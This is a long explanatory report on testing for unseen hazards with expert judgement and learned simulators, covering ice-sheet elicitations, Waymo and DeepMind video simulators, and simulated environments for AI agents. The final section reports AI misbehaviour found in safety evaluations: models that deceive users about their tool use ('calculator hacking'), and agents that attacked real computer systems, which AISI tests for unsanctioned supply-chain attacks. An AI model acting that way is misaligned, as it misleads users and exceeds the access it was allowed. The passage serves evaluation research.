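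Each expert usually gives three quantiles for each quantity. An expert who answers 50, 200 and 500 thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that fewer than 50 drivers would leave their lane, an even chance that fewer than 200 would, and a 5 per cent chance that more than 500 would. In the ice-sheet workshops, the experts discussed the questions but answered alone. They saw the combined results the next day and could revise their answers, though few did.

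The organisers should combine the answers by averaging the experts' probability distributions, not their quantiles. Suppose one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the limits of these ranges, which are quantiles, gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two ranges the experts gave.

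A combined distribution may not show why experts disagree, so the organisers should also record their reasons. Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts whether the recent acceleration in ice loss came from outside influences or natural variability. For Greenland, 18 said it came largely or entirely from outside influences. For West Antarctica, seven favoured natural variability, seven favoured outside influences and eight gave them equal weight.

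### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. These questions come from the experts' own field. The experts do not know the answers, but the organisers do or soon will. One seed question for ice-sheet experts asked how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in a particular year.

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers fall into these bins with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the N true answers that actually fell into each bin. *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* measures the mismatch as

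R = 2N · Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

R is 0 for a perfect match. The expert's statistical accuracy score is the probability that someone whose probabilities were right would, by chance, get an R at least as large as the expert's. If N is large, R follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which the organisers can use to find this probability.

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true answers fall into the four bins. About one answer should have fallen outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges, but six did. Then

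R = 20 · (0.6 · ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 · ln(0.2/0.45)) ≈ 15.0

and the accuracy score is about 0.002. An expert with 1, 4, 4 and 1 answers in the bins has an R of 0.9 and a score of 0.83.

The second score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organisers take an interval that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, with a small margin. If rᵢ is the share of this interval that bin i covers, then in the simplest version

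information = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

averaged over the questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Halving the width of the range therefore roughly doubles the score.

The expert's weight is

weight = accuracy × information, if accuracy is at least α, and 0 otherwise

The formula includes the cut-off α so that, in the long run, experts get the most weight by stating what they really believe. Accuracy affects the weight far more than information does. Even if the first expert above had twice the second's information score, the first would get less than a two-hundredth of the second's weight. With a cut-off of 0.01, the first expert would get no weight.

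Poor accuracy scores are common. Cooke and colleagues examined 530 experts in 49 studies and found that about three quarters would fail a standard statistical test of whether their probabilities were right. But luck also affects the scores. A perfectly accurate expert is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, so two such experts could score 0.9 and 0.1, and the first would get nine times the weight of the second.

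### Two elicitations about ice sheets

In 2007, the IPCC's fourth report projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 without a full contribution from the ice sheets. Resources' *Quantifying uncertainty on thin ice* explains that models of the ice sheets were not good enough. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) turned to experts instead. They invited 26, of whom 14 answered in 2010 and 13 answered again in 2012. Bamber and colleagues held a larger elicitation in 2018, with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London.

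| Elicitation | Warming by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 3.5 degrees, the experts' own estimate | 29 | 84 |
| 2018 | 2 degrees | 26 | 81 |
| 2018 | 5 degrees | 51 | 178 |

(Ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, in centimetres, from Bamber and Aspinall and from Bamber and colleagues. The 2012 figures count from 2010 and the 2018 figures from 2000.)

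The 2012 weights had a weak basis because the survey contained only four seed questions, which Bamber and Aspinall acknowledge was fewer than ideal. An expert would score about 0.25 if one true answer fell in each bin, even though half the answers would then be outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges.

The 2018 elicitation had 16 seed questions. Bamber and colleagues left out two experts who had misread parts of the questionnaire, and 8 of the remaining 20 passed the cut-off of 0.01. The researchers chose this cut-off because they wanted both workshops represented. The cut-off that gave the best combined score would have left only two experts.

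Weighting can change the result greatly. In an earlier trial with nine experts and 3 degrees of warming, equal weights gave a median of 58 centimetres and a 95th percentile of 112. The classical model gave all the weight to two experts, which lowered these figures to 31 and 72.

Bamber and colleagues also asked how the processes were linked. For example, if Greenland sheds icebergs at a rate above an expert's 95th percentile, how likely is meltwater runoff to be above its 95th percentile too? The answer would be 5 per cent if the two were independent. Including such links raised the estimates by roughly 15 per cent. With other sources of sea-level rise added, the total for 5 degrees of warming had a median of 1.11 metres and a 95th percentile of 2.38 metres.

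The IPCC's sixth report, in 2021, left expert judgements out of its main projection, a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It used the 2018 elicitation, together with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, for a separate projection in which it had low confidence. On that basis, it warned that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. The IPCC gave this higher figure no precise probability, so it treated the figure much like a scenario.

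### Whether the weights predict anything

Seed questions are useful only if experts who do well on them also do well on the questions that matter. Researchers can rarely check this directly, so they use cross-validation: they calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test the combined forecast on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of them. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

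They did better overall because their ranges were narrower. Their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, and a perfect forecaster would average 0.5. Equal weights were therefore at least as accurate but gave wider ranges. If an unexpected disaster would do much more harm than some unnecessary caution, an engineer may reasonably prefer the wider ranges, or at least want to see both.

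Some earlier cross-validation was less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen found that they beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference in 40. Both tests removed one seed question at a time, which Colson and Cooke show is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads, another gives it 20 per cent, and it lands heads exactly half the time. The two experts deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a 50 per cent chance. But if a tester removes one tail from the record, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the combined chance of the missing tail drops to 32 per cent. Removing a head lowers the combined chance of heads in the same way, so the weighted forecast always looks worse than it is.

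Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance, by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95 per cent of the shuffled panels. Only two or three such studies would be expected by chance.

The differences are therefore real in many panels, but the weights in any one study can be unstable. The 2018 ice-sheet elicitation had 16 seed questions, which allow 560 different sets of 13. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these sets, and seven of the eight received no weight under some sets and all of it under others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not a specific set of weights.

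Cross-validation also tests experts only on seed questions, and estimating last year's ice loss in Iceland may take different skills from judging whether West Antarctica will collapse. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* argues that the conditions for a good elicitation can be hard to meet when nobody has observed the phenomenon and scientists poorly understand the processes behind it. The only remedy within the classical model is to choose seed questions as close to the target as possible.

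Experts can also overlook the same things as the models. Bamber and colleagues think the high estimates in 2018 probably reflect recent studies of Antarctica, including work on collapsing ice cliffs. If later research discredits those studies, many of the experts will have been wrong in the same direction. Adding more experts who rely on the same studies would hardly help, just as adding more related climate models hardly helps.

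De Vries and van de Wal, in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that the experts in the 2013 study disagreed strongly and that the paper barely discussed this. They proposed a "consensus" distribution instead. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that this amounted to averaging quantiles, which had failed the standard accuracy test in 18 of 33 studies. Their reply is a good reason to reject the proposed method, but the complaint about disagreement was fair. A planner should know whether a wide range means all the experts are unsure or two confident groups contradict each other.

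Three quantiles also do not determine how likely the most extreme outcomes are. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* uses expert assessments to constrain a model of the Antarctic ice sheet. The results, especially in the tails, depended considerably on whether the researchers treated the assessments as uniform, beta or normal distributions. Estimating a 1-in-1,000 level from a 95th percentile requires a similar assumption about the distribution's shape.

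### Forecasts of AI progress as a test of experts

Many recent forecasts about AI can already be checked, unlike forecasts of sea level in 2100. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these AI forecasts with what happened. Some came from LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

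| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
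| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 per cent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

(Forecasts and outcomes from Todd.)

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

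The superforecasters' record of success in geopolitics did not carry over to AI, which supports the main objection to seed questions. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped, which is a reason to take seed questions from the same field as the target. But it was not enough, because the experts' errors also went mostly in one direction.

The test is weaker than its many questions make it seem, because faster progress in AI would push nearly all of these quantities up together, leaving only a few independent outcomes. Todd also compares mostly single numbers, which isn't enough to tell whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow. And predicting how fast a known trend will continue is a different task from predicting how an unseen danger will unfold.

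Shared errors matter most when a risk model multiplies several expert estimates. Suppose a model of AI misuse multiplies the number of people who attempt an attack, the share who succeed and the damage each success causes. Suppose the top of the experts' 90 per cent range for each quantity is ten times the bottom. The top of the range for total damage is then about 54 times the bottom if the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, but 1,000 times if they all move together. More capable AI could raise all three quantities at once, so the organisers should ask experts how the quantities are linked, as Bamber and colleagues did for ice sheets.

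AI systems can now act as forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters did slightly better than a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less conventional questions. An AI forecaster could answer hundreds of seed questions, which would make its accuracy score depend much less on luck. But it may have seen the answers in training, and its training data may have some of the same gaps as the data behind the learned simulator it is supposed to check.

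### What experts can add to a learned simulator

Experts can list mechanisms that the simulator may be missing. For a car in a tornado, an expert might point out that wind can partly lift the car, which leaves the tyres with less grip for braking. Engineers can then check whether simulated cars brake less well as the wind rises. Each expert should write a list before the group discusses it, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the others. The organisers should not average the lists or drop an item just because only one expert named it, since the others may not know about that mechanism.

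Experts can also supply bounds, such as the fastest rate at which a car could slow down on ice. They should set these before they see any simulations, so that the results don't influence them. Engineers can reject a simulation that breaks a physical limit, but they should look more closely at one that only falls outside an expert's 90 per cent range. Even a perfectly calibrated expert's range misses the true value one time in ten, and most experts' ranges are too narrow.

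Finally, experts can rate how plausible scenes are without knowing which are real. Suppose accident investigators watch 40 clips of cars in strong crosswinds, half of them recorded and half generated, all with the same resolution and compression. Someone guessing would identify 26 or more correctly only about 4 per cent of the time. An investigator who scores that high has probably noticed a difference and can say what it is. If nobody can tell the clips apart, that is only weak evidence that the physics is right, because a skid can look natural at the wrong speed.

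The ratings are more useful if the investigators also estimate something measurable, such as how far the wind pushes each car sideways in a second. Engineers know the answer for the recorded clips, so these can serve as seed questions to identify the most accurate investigators. In the generated clips, engineers can track the car and compare its movement with what those investigators expect, given the wind speed and the type of car. Accuracy in crosswinds is still only indirect evidence that the investigators can judge a tornado.

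## Using generated hazards to test vehicles and robots

Developers of vehicles and robots use learned simulators to evaluate the software that controls these machines. If a simulator depicts a hazard inaccurately, developers may misjudge the software.

### Waymo's generated scenes

Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator based on Genie 3, in February 2026. Engineers can give it driving commands, for example to find out whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. They can also place other road users, change the traffic lights, or describe the weather or a whole new scene in words.

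Waymo describes the pretraining videos only in general terms, so one can only infer how each scene differs from the training data:

| Generated scene | Probable kind of absence | What the data probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Missing from Waymo's drives, present in general video | Lidar readings of the funnel, and how the car handles in the wind |
| Elephant | Missing from Waymo's drives, present in general video | Lidar readings of an elephant, and how it reacts to the car |
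| Flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture | Recombination | How the car, the water and the furniture push one another |
| Tumbleweed the size of a car | Magnitude extrapolation, if the videos show only smaller ones | How hard it hits |

*Towards Safe World Models*, the October 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, points out that a dataset can contain many observations of a scene but few outcomes of a particular action in it. Tornado videos rarely come with a record of a driver's steering and braking. A simulator trained on even a large collection of them may therefore produce a funnel that looks right but a car that responds to steering as it would in calm air.

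In its announcement, Waymo shows videos and three-dimensional lidar views of these scenes but gives no accuracy figures for them. Waymo also says, again without figures, that the model stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the route of a recorded drive. The videos and lidar views show that the model can generate such scenes, but they are not evidence that a real car would fare as the simulated one does.

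### Robots in a video simulator

Google DeepMind published measurements for a similar simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), which tested policies for a two-armed robot. A policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The simulator is Veo 2, a general video model, fine-tuned on robot recordings to predict what the robot's four cameras will show if the arms follow a given series of poses. The policy receives the generated images and outputs its next movements, and the simulator then generates images of the result.

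They first compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of familiar scenes and instructions, in the simulator and on real robots. People scored each eight-second attempt as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates were strongly correlated with the real ones but lower.

The researchers then made the scenes less familiar by editing the opening picture and having a video model fill in the other camera views. They rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects for comparison. For the policy that had done best on familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that an extra soft toy on the table would affect its success least, a coloured cloth more, and a new object to pick up most. Across these changes, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.86.

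That correlation uses very few data points. If there is only one for each of the four kinds of change (small toy, large toy, cloth and new object), unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least this high about 7 per cent of the time. A correlation is also unaffected by constant errors. A simulator that predicts success rates of 20, 30 and 40 per cent when the real rates are 60, 70 and 80 per cent has a perfect correlation of 1.

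Choromanski and colleagues also measured how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes were. For each condition, they found the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition the simulator had put in the wrong order with it, then averaged these differences across all conditions. Suppose the real success rates are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the simulator swaps the top two. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.067. The study's average was 0.06, so the simulator mostly confused conditions of similar difficulty. This is good evidence that it can find a policy's weak spots, but not that its failure rate matches the real one.

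The simulated videos also helped explain failures. When the researchers told the robot to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a more familiar object. All the policies did badly with new objects, which made it hard to test whether the simulator could rank them on this task.

The policies had not been trained on these objects, but the simulator probably had, since Veo 2's pretraining videos likely include many brushes, teacups and soft toys. The study therefore tested the mildest kind of absence, and it provides no evidence about hazards stronger than any in the simulator's training data or about mechanisms missing from that data.

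To test safety, the researchers generated scenes in which an instruction could lead to harm. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. When the researchers restaged these scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes. This confirms that the simulator can find real dangers, but it doesn't show how many it misses, because they restaged scenes in which the simulated robot had already misbehaved. The simulator also had trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

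Some tests do not require predicting what happens next. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) edits camera images and checks whether a driving policy changes its plan and its stated reasons. For example, the car should plan to change lanes if a fallen tree blocks its lane, and to go straight if an image editor removes the tree. The editor only has to produce an accurate image, but the test cannot show whether the lane change would succeed.

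### How far the published evidence reaches

Wang and colleagues cite 163 works on world models and their safety and sort the evidence into four levels:

| Level | What researchers measure | Example for a car in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether predictions and stated uncertainties are right | How far the wind pushes the car |
| Planning | Whether the predictions lead to good plans | Whether the software prefers to slow down |
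| Behaviour | What happens when the machine acts | Whether the car stays on the road |
| Operational | Whether safety lasts during use | Whether it still does after a software update |

Better uncertainty estimates do not necessarily make planning safer, and a model may miss relevant hazards even when a benchmark records no collisions. Wang and colleagues found few studies that trace a wrong prediction all the way to its consequences. The research they discuss does not establish that training data covers rare hazards or that uncertainty estimates are reliable for them.

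The robot study includes measurements of its simulator at the behaviour level, but only for short tabletop tasks. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of its simulator at any level.

### How a simulation error becomes a wrong verdict

A simulated hazard that is too mild can make unsafe software look safe, and so can simulated sensors that are too good, even when the hazard is right. Suppose a car approaches a fallen tree in heavy rain at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The simulator models the tree, the road and the brakes correctly but produces clean lidar readings, so the car starts braking 60 metres from the tree and stops with 20 metres to spare. On a real road, spray hides the tree until the car is 35 metres away, and the car hits it at about 7 metres per second.

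Waymo's simulator generates camera and lidar output together. If the two agree more closely than real sensors do in a downpour, a test could also miss faults in how the software handles conflicting readings.

A physically impossible hazard can make safe software look unsafe. If a simulated pedestrian appears from nowhere two metres in front of a moving car, no software can avoid the collision. Engineers who trust the result might make the car brake harder for objects it is unsure about, which could cause rear-end collisions. Engineers are more likely to notice a false failure than a false pass, because a failure gives them a reason to watch the recording.

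Many simulator errors do not change a test's conclusion. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which manoeuvre the software ranks as safest. Engineers can look for such errors by running a scene twice, with the wind 20 per cent stronger the second time. If the car brakes in one run and swerves in the other, they need to know the real wind force before trusting either result. If it brakes both times, the extra wind did not change its choice, although it might still change the outcome.

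Repeated use of a simulator can make its errors matter more. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. For example, if a simulator gives tyres too much grip in floodwater, developers who adjust their software until it passes the simulated floods may end up with a car that drives through water too fast. A search for failures, by contrast, tends to pick out scenes in which the simulator is too pessimistic, along with real faults.

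A simulator is also less useful for testing software that has the same gaps. Floodwater can lift a manhole cover and hide the hole. If this danger is missing from the training data for both the simulator and the driving software, the simulated street will have no hidden holes and the car will pass the test.

### Correcting a failure rate with paired runs

When engineers can repeat some simulated runs in reality, they can correct the simulator's failure rate without finding the cause of its errors. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

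corrected rate = simulated failure rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, and the average covers the runs done both ways.

Suppose a vehicle fails in 200 of 10,000 simulated runs, or 2 per cent. Engineers pick 100 of these runs at random and repeat them on a real vehicle. In two, both vehicles fail. In three, only the real one does, and in the other 95 neither does. The average gap is 3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 5 per cent. Its standard error is

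√(0.0196/10,000 + 0.0291/100) ≈ 0.017

where 0.0196 is the variance of the simulated results and 0.0291 is the variance of the gaps. The usual 95 per cent interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or roughly 2 to 8 per cent.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having only 100 pairs. A million simulated runs would barely narrow the interval, while 400 pairs would halve its width. The interval is also approximate because it is based on just three mismatches. An exact calculation for three mismatches in 100 pairs puts the gap between 0.6 and 8.5 per cent, which would give a corrected rate between about 2.6 and 10.5 per cent.

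The simulator helps only if it tends to fail in the same runs as the real vehicle. Suppose both fail in only one run, the real vehicle alone fails in four, and the simulated one alone fails in one. The real vehicle still fails five times and the simulated one twice, so the corrected rate is again 5 per cent, but the margin of error is now 4.4 percentage points instead of 3.4. Counting the five real failures in 100 runs, without any simulator, would give a slightly smaller margin of 4.3 points.

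Choromanski and colleagues have the kind of data this correction needs, because they ran each policy on the same familiar scenes in simulation and in the real world. The correction would raise their simulated success rates. It would not apply to other scenes, because the paired runs have to be a random sample of the runs whose failure rate the engineers want to know. For example, the gap between simulated and real results may be much larger in a flood than in light rain.

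### Hazards nobody can stage

No such pairs exist for a car in a tornado, because engineers cannot produce a tornado on demand or repeat one from the same starting state. For other hazards, such as a child running into the road, a real test would be unethical. Engineers can still obtain partial pairs, which reproduce some of the hazard.

Closed-track tests are one source of real data for checking a simulator, because engineers can simulate each run and compare where the car stops. The European Union's 2022 rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, list tests with a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres per hour and a dummy cyclist at 15. Other tests put a dustbin or a fallen bicycle in the lane, or have the vehicle ahead brake at 6 metres per second squared or more. Comparing these runs checks detection and braking, but not how a frightened person would move, because the dummies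 follow fixed paths.

Engineers can also test components separately and combine the results. For a car approaching debris,

distance to spare = detection distance − distance travelled before braking − braking distance

Suppose tests with water spray show that the sensors first detect debris at a distance of 65 to 80 metres. The car travels 8 to 12 metres before the brakes act and needs 38 to 50 metres to stop on a wet track. In the worst case, it has 65 − 12 − 50 = 3 metres to spare. If these ranges hold in the storm, the car stops in time, and a simulated collision points to an error in the simulator. If the detection distance could be as short as 50 metres, the car could need 12 metres more than it has, and the component tests no longer establish whether it would stop in time.

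Such a bound fails if the parts affect one another in ways the tests left out. For example, a braking distance measured in still air may be too short for a car that the wind partly lifts. Engineers could measure the lift in a wind tunnel and include it, but only if they have thought of it.

Recordings of past crashes show complete events, including some that nobody would stage. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises an October 2026 European Commission analysis of a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Engineers could give a simulator the opening seconds of such recordings and check whether it predicts what followed. They should also include near-crashes and ordinary drives, because testing only on crashes would favour a simulator that predicts crashes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

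The same analysis found that, given a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the distance to the car in front identified the crash about 88 per cent of the time. Engineers could check whether simulated crashes have the same warning signs, although a crash that builds up realistically may still have an unrealistic outcome.

Waymo's simulator can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's sensors would register. Engineers could therefore use dashcam footage of a real flood as a partial test, giving the simulator the opening seconds and comparing its output with the rest. The footage would usually lack the driver's commands and lidar readings, so engineers could check the visible movement of the car and the water, but not the generated lidar.

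Each of these sources can reveal an error or narrow the range of possible outcomes, but none can provide the average gap between simulated and real results, which is needed to estimate a real failure rate for tornadoes from a simulated one.

### What the rules ask of a simulator

Safety authorities already have ways to judge whether to trust a simulation. Under NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, first issued in 2008, engineers rate several factors separately, including validation and the origin of the input data. The EU's 2022 rules similarly cover the management of the simulator, the team's experience, the description of the model, the origin of its data, and its validation and uncertainty. This assessment defines the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator, much as a differential split-sample test supports predictions only up to the conditions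 tested. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has its own annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

Rules for fully automated driving are spreading beyond Europe. A UN forum approved the first global rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the date as 24 June and says they are expected to take effect in January 2027.

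There are two versions, for two groups of countries. UN Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 applies only where a country writes it into its own law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, countries are expected to begin that process but can report that they are unable to finish it. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

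According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft global rules require manufacturers to document a simulator's assumptions, limits, uncertainty and numerical error, and to explain any differences between its results and real ones. The rules set no fixed level of accuracy but expect higher quality where the risk is greater. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and could benefit from strict rules. A late amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

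A learned simulator can meet some of these demands more easily than others:

| Demand | Can a learned simulator meet it? |
|---|---|
| Record versions and changes | Yes, but each retrained version needs new tests |
| Show the team's experience | Yes |
| Document the origin of the data | Partly, because general pretraining videos are hard to account for |
| State assumptions and limits | Partly, because there are no written equations to inspect |
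| Estimate numerical error | Not in the usual way |
| Compare with real results | Yes for conditions engineers can record or stage, otherwise only in part |

Numerical error is the difference between a simulator's output and the exact solution of its equations. Suppose a physics-based simulator calculates braking from 20 metres per second in steps of 0.1 seconds, holding the speed constant within each step. If the car slows by 5 metres per second every second, the simulator gives a stopping distance of 41 metres. With steps of 0.05 seconds, it gives 40.5. Halving the step removes half a metre, so engineers can infer that the exact answer is close to 40. A video model has no written equations, so there is no exact solution for its output to approach. Engineers need real recordings to measure how its errors grow over a rollout.

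The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported the global rules but called their demands on simulation too prescriptive. It objected that the demands cover even the qualifications of individual staff, yet include no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The missing benchmark matters especially for learned simulators. A manufacturer could document a large gap between simulated and real skids and still not know whether it is too large. London suggests the rules set no threshold because accuracy depends heavily on how engineers configure a simulator, and reports that an industry group is working on common measures.

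Regulators are still working on these questions. GlobalAutoRegs lists both a guidance document from 13 November 2026 that covers test environments and plans for further work on the credibility of simulations. Japan has proposed examining whether driving systems built as a single AI model need their own rules, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to trace the cause of an accident. It is similarly hard to see how learned simulators produce their output or to trace the cause of their errors.

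Under the EU's 2022 rules, a vehicle cannot be approved on simulation alone, and the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of real tests. These rules cover only the conditions in which the manufacturer says the vehicle will operate. If the manufacturer excludes tornadoes, the authority does not have to consider them, although a car already on the road could still meet one. Engineers can use a generated tornado to look for faults in that situation, but passing that test does not give them a measured failure rate for the car's safety case.

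## Using simulated settings to test AI agents for unseen failures

Developers of AI agents, like engineers who cannot stage a tornado, need to test for dangers they cannot safely create. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a command line. An untested agent connected to a real payment system might empty an account, so developers have a second language model simulate the payment system.

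### How a language model plays the world around an agent

To use a tool, an agent writes a command, for example to delete a folder. Normally a program carries out the command and returns the result. In a simulated test, the command goes to another language model, along with descriptions of the tool and scenario and a record of everything that has happened so far. This model writes a reply the tool might have given, and the agent decides what to do next. Language models can also play the user and anyone the agent contacts. Another model usually judges from the transcript whether the agent did anything harmful.

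Suppose a simulated user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of old accounts. The simulator returns a message that the deletion worked. If the agent then lists the files, the simulator has to leave that folder out. If the folder held the only copy of the accounts, the simulated user should complain. The test reveals the mistake without destroying any real files. Such a simulator is a world model like Waymo's, but it predicts text instead of images.

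ToolEmu, from 2023, was an early system of this kind. *MIRAGE* (2026), which presents a simulator for testing software services, notes that ToolEmu works from written descriptions of the tools, and that its developers checked the replies only for plausibility, not against those of a real service. A plausible but inaccurate reply can change a test's result. For example, a real bank might block large transfers to a new payee for a day, while a simulated bank approves them at once and lets the agent lose the money.

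For some purposes, a simulator only needs to produce plausible replies. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated customers before release. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to decide which versions to improve or drop, and relies on results with real customers to decide what to deploy.

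### How realistic the simulations are

OpenAI has measured realism more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Real users wrote the openings, so the researchers don't have to invent scenarios. When the new model uses tools, a language model simulates the tools.

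Researchers tested the simulated tools on coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A judge, also a language model, saw the real ending of a session and a simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the project's code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

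This is a good result for ordinary sessions, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and a judge may overlook mistakes it would make itself. Williams and colleagues also note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. An agent that does something unprecedented takes such a path, so the simulation may be least realistic for the unseen failures that testers most need to find.

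They also forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Over several releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of changes of at least 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming no change.

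The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

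Even a perfect simulator can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

### Withholding incidents that are already known

Calculator hacking also provides something close to a withheld-hazard test. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. The method was more useful for revealing that the behaviour existed than for estimating its frequency, which it got wrong by a factor of 21 for a later model.

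Many agent tests start from known incidents instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one after several agents had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to provoke such attacks. The test is a sensible way to check whether other models would launch similar attacks, but it provides little evidence that the method can find a failure nobody has seen.

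To test whether simulated settings can reveal unseen failures, evaluators could give the language model that writes the scenarios only the incidents known before a certain date, then check whether its scenarios provoke a type of failure discovered later. A second scenario-writing model, also given the later incident, would serve as the control. The models that write and simulate the scenarios must predate the incident, since their training data may otherwise include it.

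A good result may also not extend to different failures if developers trained the tested agent to avoid a known incident. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September 2026 to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to an earlier incident. It added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

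### Replaying a real incident

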